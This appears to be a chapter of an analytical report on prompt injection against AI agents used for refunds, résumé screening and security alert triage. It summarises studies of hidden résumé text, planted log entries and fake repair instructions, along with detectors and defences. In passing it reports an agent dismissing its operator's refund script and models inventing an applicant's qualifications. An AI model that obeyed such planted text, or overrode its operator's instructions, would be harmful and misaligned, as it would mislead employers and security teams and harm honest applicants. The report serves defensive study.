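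In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a related design without attackers. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. For the other, a program chose each step and supplied only that step's instructions and tools. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or misordered any tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of inputs the agent got right. With the program, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.56 to 0.72 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.44 to 0.65, so the smaller model with the program scored higher than the larger one without it. When customers left out necessary information, GPT-4o still reached only 0.53.

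Code can't detect a cracked screen, and it will treat a lost parcel as delivered if the courier marked it that way. For damage claims, the company still has to rely on the customer's word or photograph. An honest customer needs a person who can overrule the program when the order record is wrong or when the customer has a good reason that the rules don't cover.

Limiting the agent's tools to the case at hand reduces what a persuaded agent can do. Check Point suggests asking whether permissions fit the user, the session and the task. A refund function tied to one order can't refund another, and if it only pays back to the original card, nobody can redirect the money. One attacker in TACT-Bench wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which such a function could not issue. This restriction would inconvenience customers whose card has expired or who received the item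 as a gift. Starting a new session for every request might also help, because an earlier friendly exchange helped the attackers so much, but customers with two problems would have to explain themselves twice.

A refund ceiling limits the size of each error but doesn't make errors less frequent. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with authority to refund $500 passed an $899 claim to the billing department. The customer had paid for a feature that didn't work but still had to wait. The agent also dismissed its operator's script for discouraging refunds as a prompt injection. An agent could dismiss a refund limit in its instructions the same way, so the refund function should enforce the ceiling. Like a trading cap, the ceiling has to apply to a total, in this case all refunds to the same customer. The right amount depends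 on the expected loss, as with any cap on an agent's actions.

For account changes, the company can also wait a day or two and notify the old address so that the owner can object. This measure ranks last because it works only if the owner reads the notice and acts on it, and none of these benchmarks tests a delay. The victims included Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee. She told Reuters that it took about 5 to 10 minutes to reinstate her account, and wrote on X that she had received several reset requests. With a delay, such warnings would give an owner time to stop the change. The wait is hardest on people whose account a thief already controls, because they stay locked out for longer. If the thief has changed the address on file, the notice goes to the thief, who can object to the owner's attempt to recover the account.

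## Hidden text in résumés and the ranking of candidates

An employer with hundreds of new résumés has little to check them against on the first day, whereas an airline can look up whether a passenger bought insurance. The applicant writes the whole résumé and controls how it looks on the page. Some applicants use that control to include text that the software reads but the recruiter doesn't see.

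### Text that software reads and people don't see

Applicants usually send a résumé as a PDF, which stores the font, size, colour and position of each piece of text so that a viewer can draw the page. A text-extraction program collects the characters and usually discards these details. An applicant can therefore hide words by matching them to the background colour, making them too small to notice, or placing them beyond the edge of the page or behind another object, and the program may still extract them. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes nine ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages, including fonts that display different characters from those stored in the file.

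Converting a PDF to plain text also removes the text's colour, position and font, as Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs*. A guard that receives only the plain text therefore can't tell that a line was hidden.

Many screening systems then sort the text into fields such as skills, experience and education, and some drop applicants who lack a required keyword. A language model compares each remaining résumé with the job description and returns a label, a score or a place in a ranking. Sorting can remove a hidden instruction to the model, because there is no field for instructions, but a skill listed in hidden text goes into the skills field and counts like any other.

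### One résumé in a hundred

The best evidence on how often applicants do this comes from hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) reports a search of 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ's systems, which flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden injections.

| | Applicant-matching product | Employers' applicant databases |
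|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to November 2025 | July 2019 to December 2025 |
| Résumés | 83,277 | 113,405 |
| Flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Of these, data injection | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Of these, instruction injection | 9.5% | 4.3% |

More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid lists of skills, work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement, with no instructions to the model. Skills were the most common. By these percentages, only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. The researchers did not check whether the hidden skills were false, so some applicants may have hidden skills they really have.

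Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer hidden skills because these work on almost any screening system, including a simple keyword filter. This fits the history in the employers' databases, where the share of flagged résumés was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. The early cases were mostly hidden skills and job text, presumably aimed at keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they can't test either idea with their data.

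Duke University's announcement of the study gives a different impression of the trend. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, writes that cases of hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Over those months, the share of résumés with hidden text in the matching product fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%. Both can be true if the product handled roughly ten times as many résumés at the end as at the start. In that case, recruiters had more cases to deal with, although the average applicant had become less likely to hide text.

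The study counts attempts but doesn't measure whether they won anyone a job, because the files contained no hiring decisions. The researchers also chose not to test planted text on live systems, since that could have harmed real applicants. Kingery adds that people make hireEZ's final decisions, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. The study therefore estimates only exposure, e in the loss formula.

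### Two detectors that look at the page

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, and hireEZ now uses both. The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with simple rules that look for tiny type, text close to the background colour, and places where the file contains words but the page looks nearly blank. It sends only the suspicious excerpts to GPT-5 to check whether they look like manipulation or an accident. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives GPT-5 images of all the pages and the extracted text, and prompts it to identify text missing from the images.

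The researchers compared the detectors on the 62,029 résumés that both could process, and then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that really contain manipulation. The cascade's precision is (517 + 0.6 × 276) / 793, or 86.1%, and the visual comparison's is (517 + 41) / 602, or 92.7%. The visual comparison had higher precision but found fewer manipulated résumés, an estimated 558 against the cascade's 683.

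The visual comparison is also slower and far more expensive. The cascade takes 1.35 seconds and costs a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the visual comparison takes almost 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents. For 200,000 résumés, that comes to about $20 against $2,680. The cascade's mistakes mostly involved decorative text and leftover watermarks. The visual comparison's mistakes were often hallucinations in which the model reported that visible text was hidden.

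The researchers counted cases with the cascade and call the resulting 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some. But the count also includes false alarms. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flags would be correct, which lowers the share to 0.9%. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no missed cases, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 more cases among the 61,151. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1% or as high as 4%.

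Three existing general guards did badly when the researchers tested them on a mix of 100 confirmed injections and 9,900 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

| Guard | Injections caught, of 100 | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 45.5% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel flagged more than 9,000 of the 10,000 résumés, judging by its figures. The other two detectors look for commands, and a hidden list of programming languages reads like an honest one. Hidden commands can be hard to catch too. In Thienpreecha and Subramanian's test, the planted text consisted of commands, but PromptGuard caught only 25.2% of the injected files when it read the extracted text.

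Their own detector, which combines features of the file with its text, caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. On a kind of injection left out of its training, which hides the message as an acrostic, it did worse than chance at telling the injected file from its harmless counterpart. All their files were synthetic one-page documents, so real résumés could be harder to classify.

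### One sentence in a ranking of ten

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of planted text once it reaches the model. They gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 a job advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten invented résumés in plain text, and asked each model to rank the applicants from 1 (best) to 10. In one pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In the other, half had five years and half had ten.

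The researchers then added one sentence to one résumé. The sentence either praised the applicant or ordered the model to treat the applicant as better than all the others. Neither version mentioned a new qualification. They ran each condition 100 times, and the table shows the average number of places the applicant gained.

| Applicant with the added sentence | DeepSeek, praise | DeepSeek, order | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, order |
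|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pool | 4.158 | 4.086 | 0.638 | 2.364 |
| Mixed pool, stronger applicant | 1.456 | 1.964 | 0.112 | 1.028 |
| Mixed pool, weaker applicant | 3.038 | 6.496 | −0.044 | 2.636 |

Ten ranks always add up to 55, so when one applicant gains places, the others lose the same number in total. If one applicant gains 4.158 places, the nine others lose an average of 4.158 / 9, or 0.46 places, each. The loss is uneven. An applicant who climbs from sixth to first pushes five people down by one place and leaves the other four where they were. If the employer interviews the top three, only the person who was third loses an interview.

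In the equal pool, an applicant starts at rank 5.5 on average, so moving to first place gives the largest possible average gain, 4.5 places. With DeepSeek, one sentence of praise produced 92% of that gain.

Baxi and colleagues conclude that hidden text has less effect when applicants differ in quality. Their averages for praise and for GPT-4o-mini support this, but orders to DeepSeek are a clear exception. If DeepSeek normally ranks by experience, the weaker applicants start in places 6 to 10, or 8 on average. A gain of 6.496 places then moves a weaker applicant to about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience.

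This result hardly depends on the assumption about sorting. Since nobody can rank above first, the weaker applicants could gain an average of 6.496 places only if their average starting rank was about 7.5 or worse. The stronger applicants gained less because they started near the top and could rise at most about two places. Averaged over both groups, an order raised applicants by 4.23 places, slightly more than in the equal pool.

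The researchers also write that weaker applicants can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. When the hidden text gave DeepSeek an order, the weaker applicant moved up in 93.2% of rounds. Praise worked in only 41.0% of rounds, but the average gain across all rounds was 3.038 places. The successful rounds must therefore have averaged a gain of at least 7.4 places, enough to move the applicant almost to the top.

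These numbers come from one job and two planted sentences, and years of experience were the only intended difference in quality. Résumés with more varied evidence might make a model more likely to ignore the planted sentence. A larger model isn't necessarily safer. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (2025) tested planted text in document rankings outside hiring, and attacks on the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini, often succeeded more than 99% of the time.

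### When many applicants do it

Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once. In the equal pool, the gain shrank as more applicants used the sentence. With DeepSeek, the share who moved up approached zero once about 80% of applicants used it.

A simple model shows why. Suppose k of ten equal applicants inject and the language model always puts them above the rest. They share places 1 to k, so their average place is (k + 1)/2. Without any injection it would be 5.5, so each gains

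5.5 − (k + 1)/2 = (10 − k)/2

places on average. The honest applicants share the places below and lose k/2 each.

| Applicants who inject | Average gain for each | Average loss for each honest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

When every applicant uses the injected sentence, it no longer distinguishes anyone, and the average gain in rank must be zero. Baxi and colleagues infer that screening becomes more resilient as manipulation spreads. The advantage from injection does shrink, but honest applicants rank lower and lower, until the last remaining one is tenth.

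An applicant who believes that everyone else is injecting text also has as much to gain from doing it as the first applicant who did. In this model, an applicant who joins k others in injecting text moves from an average place of (k + 11)/2 to (k + 2)/2, a gain of 4.5 places for any k.

Real applicant pools seem to be near the top of the table. At hireEZ's rate, a job with 200 applicants would get two résumés with hidden text on average.

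### Labels in place of ranks

Some AI screeners judge each applicant separately. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested this design on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. The model labeled each applicant as not a match, a potential match or a strong match. The researchers planted four kinds of text in four places in the profile and counted an attack as successful if the label rose. The table shows six of the twelve model settings they tested.

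| Model | Order to the model | Invented experience | Hidden keywords | False change to the job's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 40.0% | 6.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 28.9% | 13.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.2% | 8.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
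| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 99.6% | 82.4% | 99.5% |

On most models, the most effective text was a claim that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. It also included an instruction about which label to give, so it combined data injection with instruction injection. Hidden keywords, which are closest to what most of hireEZ's applicants used, were the least effective on most models. In ten of the twelve settings, they raised the label in 6.6% to 22.5% of cases. If 1% of applicants hide keywords and the keywords work one time in ten, about one application in a thousand gets a better label than it should. The experiment did not include a keyword filter, which might be easier to fool than these models.

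Attack success rates are hard to compare between models, because an applicant who already has the top label can't rise. A small DeepSeek model gave that label to 34% of applicants without any attack, so attacks on it could succeed at most about 66% of the time. GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning must have given it to very few, since attacks on it succeeded about 95% of the time. A model that rarely gives the top label can therefore look more vulnerable than one that gives it often. This can't explain why high reasoning cut the success rate on GPT-5 Mini to about 20%.

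A label raised by injected text isn't always wrong, since the models disagreed widely even without that text. On the same 463 pairs, the small DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of applicants as potential or strong matches and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%. Three annotators with experience of hiring for software jobs also disagreed, giving the same label to only 20 of 61 pairs.

All three human reviewers rejected 19 of those pairs, which makes these the clearest test of error. The models accepted 5.3% of them without planted text and 42.2% with it, though 19 pairs is a small sample.

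Mu and colleagues then tried two defences, apparently on the open-weight model Qwen3 8B. The first added a line to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The second, FIDS, trained the model further on general conversations with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learned to point out text that didn't belong.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Applicants without planted text whom the model accepted |
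|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Line in the prompt | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| FIDS training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The paper gives the combined defence a utility score of 80.6% because acceptance fell by 19.4 percentage points, which is 42% of the applicants the model used to accept. Some of those no longer accepted may have been poor matches, given how little the annotators agreed. But if 1% of applicants plant text, this defence would turn away far more honest applicants than it would stop cheats. The line in the prompt also had almost no effect on false job requirements, which still succeeded 80.7% of the time.

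### A convincing case for the worst candidate

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), a small case study from February 2026, examined the reasons a model gives, which a recruiter might hope to use to notice when something has gone wrong. Wirth presented three invented applicants for a data science job in Mannheim to two versions of Qwen3 30B, one standard and one trained to reason before answering. One applicant had a doctorate and the right skills, another was a decent second choice, and the third had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier.

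Both versions chose the doctor when the résumés contained no hidden text. After Wirth hid an instruction in the cashier's résumé, both recommended the cashier. The standard version invented experience with programming tools, which a recruiter could disprove by reading the résumé. The reasoning version argued that the cashier, as a native German speaker, would fit in best in Mannheim. Checking the résumé would not expose this argument, because the cashier is in fact a native speaker.

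When a longer instruction made absurd demands, such as presenting a mediocre grade as a strength, the standard version of the model left out the grade. The reasoning version complied, but its recommendation revealed that it was reframing a weakness.

The case study gives no success rates, and Wirth notes that the same errors might not appear in every run. It is compatible with the GPT-5 Mini result, because reasoning may make planted text less likely to mislead a model but make the model's explanation more persuasive when it does. A recruiter can't treat the model's explanation as an independent check, because the planted text may have shaped it.

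### Who loses, and whether it is discrimination

When hidden text lifts a cheater's ranking, it most clearly harms the honest applicant just above the cutoff, who drops below it and has no way to find out why. The employer wastes some hours interviewing a weaker candidate, or loses much more by hiring one. A single cheat does little harm to applicants at the top and bottom of the list. Defences shift some of the harm to other honest applicants, such as those who use an unusual résumé template or are rejected by a stricter model.

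A ranking that rewards hidden text is biased in the everyday sense, but that alone does not make it unlawful discrimination. Discrimination law generally covers employers who treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, or who use a method that disadvantages such a group without sufficient justification. Honesty is not one of those characteristics, so an applicant who loses a place to someone who used hidden text will usually have no discrimination claim on that ground alone.

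The employer's reaction could create a disparity between groups of applicants. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, warns that false alarms are unlikely to fall evenly, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates available to an applicant. The hireEZ data give a rough idea of the size of the problem. In the matching product, the cascade flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia and 1.01% in North America. If an employer rejected everyone it flagged, 98.7% of applicants in Asia and 99.0% in North America would pass. A traditional rule of thumb in US employment law treats a method as suspect when one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of another's, and the gap here is far smaller than that.

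However, region is a poor stand-in for legally protected groups, and the résumés had no names. The stricter models deserve more attention because a defence that cuts acceptance from 46% to 27% could easily affect some groups more than others. An employer would have to compare pass rates between groups to find out. The law firm Mintz, in *AI Prompt Injections*, advises employers to test their screening tools regularly for biased or manipulated outcomes and keep records in case someone challenges a decision.

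### Reading only what a person would see

The most direct safeguard is to convert each page to an image, read the text back with optical character recognition (OCR), and give the screener only that text. This removes both hidden instructions and skills listed in hidden text. Nobody has to decide whether the applicant meant to cheat, and an honest applicant with an unusual template is not penalized.

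The main drawback is that OCR can misread a word, mix up columns or pick up faint text that people would miss. Murray's tool blurs low-contrast areas to reduce the last problem. To detect hidden text, it looks for passages that resemble known commands and then checks whether they are visible on the drawn page. It found the hidden text in all 26 test files and had a false positive rate of about 0.092% on a collection of 3,402 documents that included CVs. Because it checks only passages that look like commands, it would probably miss a hidden list of skills. An employer who wants to catch such lists has to compare the whole page, as hireEZ's visual detector does.

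If the screener reads only visible text, a flag matters much less. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them. The hireEZ figures support this, since about 14 of every 100 résumés the cascade flags contain no manipulation. Some of the rest may come from people who didn't know their template contained hidden text. A recruiter can score the visible version and see whether the hidden text would have changed the result.

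### Checking facts and looking again at the shortlist

Baxi and colleagues recommend relying less on free-form self-description and more on structured facts backed by evidence. A form with fields for degrees, licences and dates of employment leaves no room for self-praise or instructions to the AI. Applicants can still enter false skills, so the employer has to confirm entries with the university, licensing body or former employer.

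An employer can't check the claims of 200 applicants with their former employers and universities, but it can do so for the ten it wants to interview. It should keep the next few names in reserve, so that if a claim turns out to be false, the interview goes to the applicant who was displaced by it. Checking is hardest on applicants whose former employer has closed or whose university answers slowly, and they need more time or another way to prove their claims. For skills that no record can confirm, a short work test is better evidence than a list on a résumé.

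The researchers also suggest extra scrutiny near the cutoff, but their own results show that this isn't enough. DeepSeek ranked the weaker applicant with the planted instruction at about 1.5, far above any cutoff, so checking borderline cases would miss the cheat. These checks could still help honest applicants who were pushed off the shortlist. Each successful cheat moves an honest applicant down by at most one place, so with two cheats among 200 applicants, anyone wrongly left out should be within two places of the cutoff.

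A second review should therefore cover the whole shortlist and a few people below it. The reviewer should read each résumé as it looks on the page before seeing the model's rank or reasons. As with any system that uses human review, this safeguard depends on how much recruiters correct the AI's advice.

### Exaggeration in plain sight

An applicant who can't hide text can still put it in plain view. Barach's detector missed four of 72 planted texts, and all four were visible. Barach argues, reasonably, that visibility protects the employer because an instruction to the screening software looks bad to any human who reads it. The argument doesn't apply to praise, though. The sentence that gained 4.158 places with DeepSeek only called the applicant exceptionally well qualified, and many honest résumés contain similar claims.

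Reading the rendered page doesn't filter out self-praise that is visible on it. An employer can reduce the effect of such a sentence by removing it before scoring, or by choosing a model that mostly ignores it, as GPT-4o-mini did. To test for the effect, an employer only needs to add the sentence to a few old résumés and compare their ranks with and without it.

Inflated facts are harder to detect. An applicant who claims to have led a project after only helping with it has hidden no text and given the model no instructions. The former employer may confirm the dates and job title without knowing who led the project, and the claim may mislead a recruiter as easily as it misleads the model. Applicants did this long before software read résumés, and an interviewer who asks detailed questions about the project is still the person most likely to discover the exaggeration.

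## Security alerts that are wrongly dismissed

When an AI agent wrongly closes a security alert, usually nobody looks at it again, and the intruder who triggered it can continue the attack. A mistake in hiring can be caught later, because an exaggerated résumé still leads to an interview, where someone can ask about it.

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Detection rules search the logs and raise an alert when something looks suspicious, such as 50 failed logins in a minute. The team then triages the alerts, deciding which need investigation and how urgently. A centre can receive thousands of alerts a day, and the many false alarms exhaust its analysts, according to *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners from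 December 2022 to September 2025. These practitioners mostly used language models as advisers and rarely let them handle an incident from start to finish.

### Text that the intruder writes

Log entries contain text chosen by the people whose activity they record. This includes the address someone requests from a web server, the browser name sent with the request, and the username entered in a failed login. Senders also choose the contents of web forms and many email headers.

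An attacker can write text into these logs with just a failed login. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), Pandey and Bhujang point out that one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it, and the defender's software then delivers both to the model. But the attacker does not write everything the model receives, since the logging system supplies the time of the event and the security team wrote the detection rule that fired.

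### From alert to outcome

The software company Elastic described the triage system that its own security team was running in July 2026. An alert goes through up to five steps:

1. Fixed database queries look for familiar harmless explanations, and the software closes the alert if it finds one.
2. Further queries collect background from more than 20 sources, such as the user's recent logins.
3. A triage agent reads this background and selected fields of the alert, then gives a verdict and a confidence level. If the agent is highly confident that the alert is false, the software closes it.
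4. Otherwise, the software opens a case, and specialised agents add what they find without judging it.
5. A review agent reads the whole case and gives a final verdict. The software closes the case if this agent is highly confident of a false alarm, and can raise the severity and message an analyst if it is highly confident of an attack.

The process takes under three minutes, compared with 30 for a person. If planted text gets a harmless event escalated, analysts waste time on a decoy. If it gets a real attack downgraded, the alert waits behind less important ones, and if it gets the alert closed, the investigation ends. Some agents also respond to alerts by changing settings or installing software, and planted text can get them to carry out the attack as a supposed fix.

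### Four kinds of planted text

In May 2026 Pandey and Bhujang tested four classes of planted text:

- a direct order to drop earlier instructions and call the event harmless
- a false claim of authority, such as a note that seems to come from a security manager
- fake structure, which imitates the end of the log data followed by an official verdict
- an order made to look like encoded data

The researchers generated 200 log entries for each task. Of these, 120 showed attacks, such as password guessing, and they injected text into one field of each. GPT-4o-mini then had to label the entry, summarise it or recommend a response. An injection succeeded if the model labelled the entry benign, wrote a summary that left out the attack or accepted the planted verdict, or recommended doing nothing. Four classes, three tasks and four levels of defence (including none) made 48 combinations.

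The table shows the two classes that worked best. In the last two columns, the researchers also labelled the fields as untrusted.

| Task and planted text | No defence | Fields labelled as untrusted | Suspicious phrases removed | Answer limited to set options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, fake structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
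| Summary, fake structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, fake structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| **Average, all tasks and classes** | **26.6%** | **17.3%** | **13.2%** | **11.8%** |

Direct orders never produced a benign label, and the fake encoding failed on every task. These failures are a rough control because they show that GPT-4o-mini could recognise the attacks despite the extra text. Nearly all of the 68% and 96% must therefore come from what the planted text claimed. The published rates cover only attack entries, so they don't show whether a defence also made the model flag more harmless entries.

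The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Pandey and Bhujang report that fake structure led it to leave out the attack or play it down, but almost never to label it explicitly as benign. A monitor that checked only for wrong labels would miss these omissions and understatements. However, the one example they print of a successful attack on a summary describes the traffic as classified as benign, so their scoring may have missed some explicit labels.

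An intruder who chose the best attack class for each task would succeed 33%, 38% and 20% of the time against limited answers, and 22%, 35% and 21% of the time against phrase removal. These rates give no clear reason to prefer limited answers, although limited answers look like the best defence on average. The rates are two to three times the averages, which include two attack classes that hardly ever worked.

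The researchers also built a simple simulated analyst from the findings of earlier papers. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labelling system, but they never succeeded when GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. Success rates from older models, including GPT-4o-mini, can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

### Rates on other models

The July 2026 study *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, by Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, found much higher rates. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contain planted text meant to hide activity, create false alarms, leak information or take over the output. On average, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time across three production models, which are not named in the abstract. Attacks that split the planted text across several entries, so that no single entry looked suspicious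 to a filter, still succeeded 76.4% of the time. Filtering the input, strengthening the prompt and checking the output together cut successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

The number of log entries a model reads at once can matter as much as the choice of model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open-weight models, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on summaries of web logs. The planted text was meant to make the models list an attacker's email address in the summary as the contact for the incident. This worked in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall, but in 60.4% of runs with one planted entry among ten. With one among 50, the models always received the entry and never followed it. With one among 100, the search step never retrieved the entry, so that result doesn't show whether the models would have resisted it. A large log is poor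 protection in practice, because analysts often narrow a search to a few suspicious entries.

The wording of the analyst's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, tested forensic agents, which examine a computer after a suspected break-in. An intruder who already controlled the computer had left text on it to make the agent report that it found no threat. Nakajima ran four models with four styles of request, 50 times each. With casual or brief requests, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of runs on Qwen3-235B, 96% on gpt-oss-120B, 88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 34% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the request required the answer in a strict form, the rate was 12% on gpt-oss-120B and zero on the other three.

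This seems to contradict Pandey and Bhujang, who found that false authority worked more often when the answer had to be one of a few labels (33%) than when the fields were only marked as untrusted (15%). But the forms differed, since Nakajima's had spaces for reasons and signs of an attack, and the request set out the steps of the investigation. Requiring the model to list evidence may protect it better than limiting its answers, but neither experiment tests the two separately.

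| Study | Models | Without a defence | With the strongest defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o-mini | 27% on average, 96% at most | 12% on average, 38% at most |
| Karanjai and colleagues | Three production models | 83% on average, 88% at most | 8% |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Five small open-weight models | 16% on average, 60% with one planted entry in ten | None tested |
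| Nakajima | gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B, two Gemini 2.5 models | 0% to 100%, depending on the request | 0% to 12% |

The studies counted different effects and averaged over different attacks, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. It does suggest that simple defences stop most but not all planted text.

Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, an evaluation at DEF CON 34 (a hacker conference held in August 2026), traced which attacker-written fields are preserved when data enters a company's log system. It then tested whether text in those fields reached the agents and influenced them. This matters because the other experiments mostly give the text to the model directly, while a real log system may shorten or reformat it first. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, blocked analysis and misused tools as possible results, but does not name any models or give rates.

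A success rate per log entry can also overstate the chance of hiding a whole intrusion, because an intruder who wants to stay hidden needs the agent to dismiss every alert. If an intrusion sets off three alerts, each with an independent 33% chance of dismissal, the agent dismisses all three only 3.6% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since text that misleads a model once is likely to mislead it again. An intruder who wants the agent to make one harmful change needs only one attempt to work.

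### A summary with the wrong source

In 2025, *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, showed how planted text can misdirect an investigation. A consultant placed text in the logs of a web server and two login systems, then asked language models to summarise the logs. The summaries gave a false network address as the source and didn't mention the change. In the Windows example, the summary also named the payroll department's computer as the origin of a failed login, so an analyst might have investigated payroll while the real attack continued elsewhere. Windows had recorded usernames of at least 120 characters, despite a documented limit of 20, which left plenty of room for planted text.

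The consultant reported the long fields to Microsoft. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, a later post, Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That decision concerned the Windows log fields, so it is little evidence about Microsoft's AI security products. LevelBlue tested unnamed models with a short prompt of its own and shows one response per example, so its demonstrations establish that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

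### Alerts that lead to harmful repairs

Agents that fix problems can do more damage than agents that only describe them. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that maintain a company's software, find the cause of errors and propose a repair. Using only the public website, attackers caused errors whose log entries contained a plausible but false explanation and a matching repair, such as reverting a program to an older version with known security holes.

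The agents, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and managed three simulated services, proposed or carried out the repair the attackers wanted in 90% of 180 trials. With GPT-4.1 and the more careful of two agent designs, the rate was still 82.2%. Some agents looked up the exact version of the affected software and added it to the false explanation, which would make the repair more convincing to a human reviewer.

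For comparison, the researchers tried ten standard forms of instruction injection on the set-up that had been easiest to attack. All ten failed, and the agent reported the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs. A false diagnosis, by contrast, offers a repair agent the kind of information it is looking for. Wang and Saxena's trading agent likewise followed false news far more often than planted instructions.

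The same pattern may explain two very different results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *LogJack* (April 2026), Shah tested eight models on cloud logs containing planted commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 executed none of them exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B executed 86.2%. In August, the security company Tenet reported that its attack succeeded 90% of the time against Claude Code, a programming agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tenet disguised its text as a security scanner's finding with a fix attached, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The tools and permissions also differed, so the disguise may not explain the whole gap.

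Tenet demonstrated the attack on agents connected to three commercial services. Cloudflare, which protects websites, correctly blocked and logged a request containing the planted text. A Cursor programming agent later read the log and changed the site's address records as a supposed repair, which would send the site's visitors and email to the attacker. Fake errors in Datadog and Sentry, which collect error reports, led agents to install a malicious package. Sentry's AI agent also repeated the false repair as its own finding, and Cursor then trusted it.

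Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be vulnerable. It reported the attacks to all three services and said everything fixable had been fixed before its talk. It also said the services acknowledge that they can't fix the underlying weakness at their end. A log service has to record what visitors send, and it doesn't control which agents its customers connect or what those agents may change.

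### Why nobody complains

None of these sources reports a real case in which planted text hid an intrusion from an AI analyst. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026) describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. Nakajima does cite a real attempt by attackers, malware described by Check Point in 2025 that contained text meant to make an AI reader declare it clean.

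The absence of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary closed alert. In *The Weight of Evidence*, presented at DEF CON 34, Wilson of Microsoft reported that changing a single piece of evidence could alter a triage agent's verdict while its reasoning stayed coherent. Wilson therefore recommends measuring silent closures before noisy escalations.

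A wrongly dismissed alert is harder to find than a bad refund or a lost booking. Refund money leaves an account that someone will eventually check, and a customer who loses a booking complains. But an intruder has no reason to reveal the mistake, and the people whose data is at risk don't know that the alert existed. The chance of catching the error in time, c in the loss formula, is therefore low.

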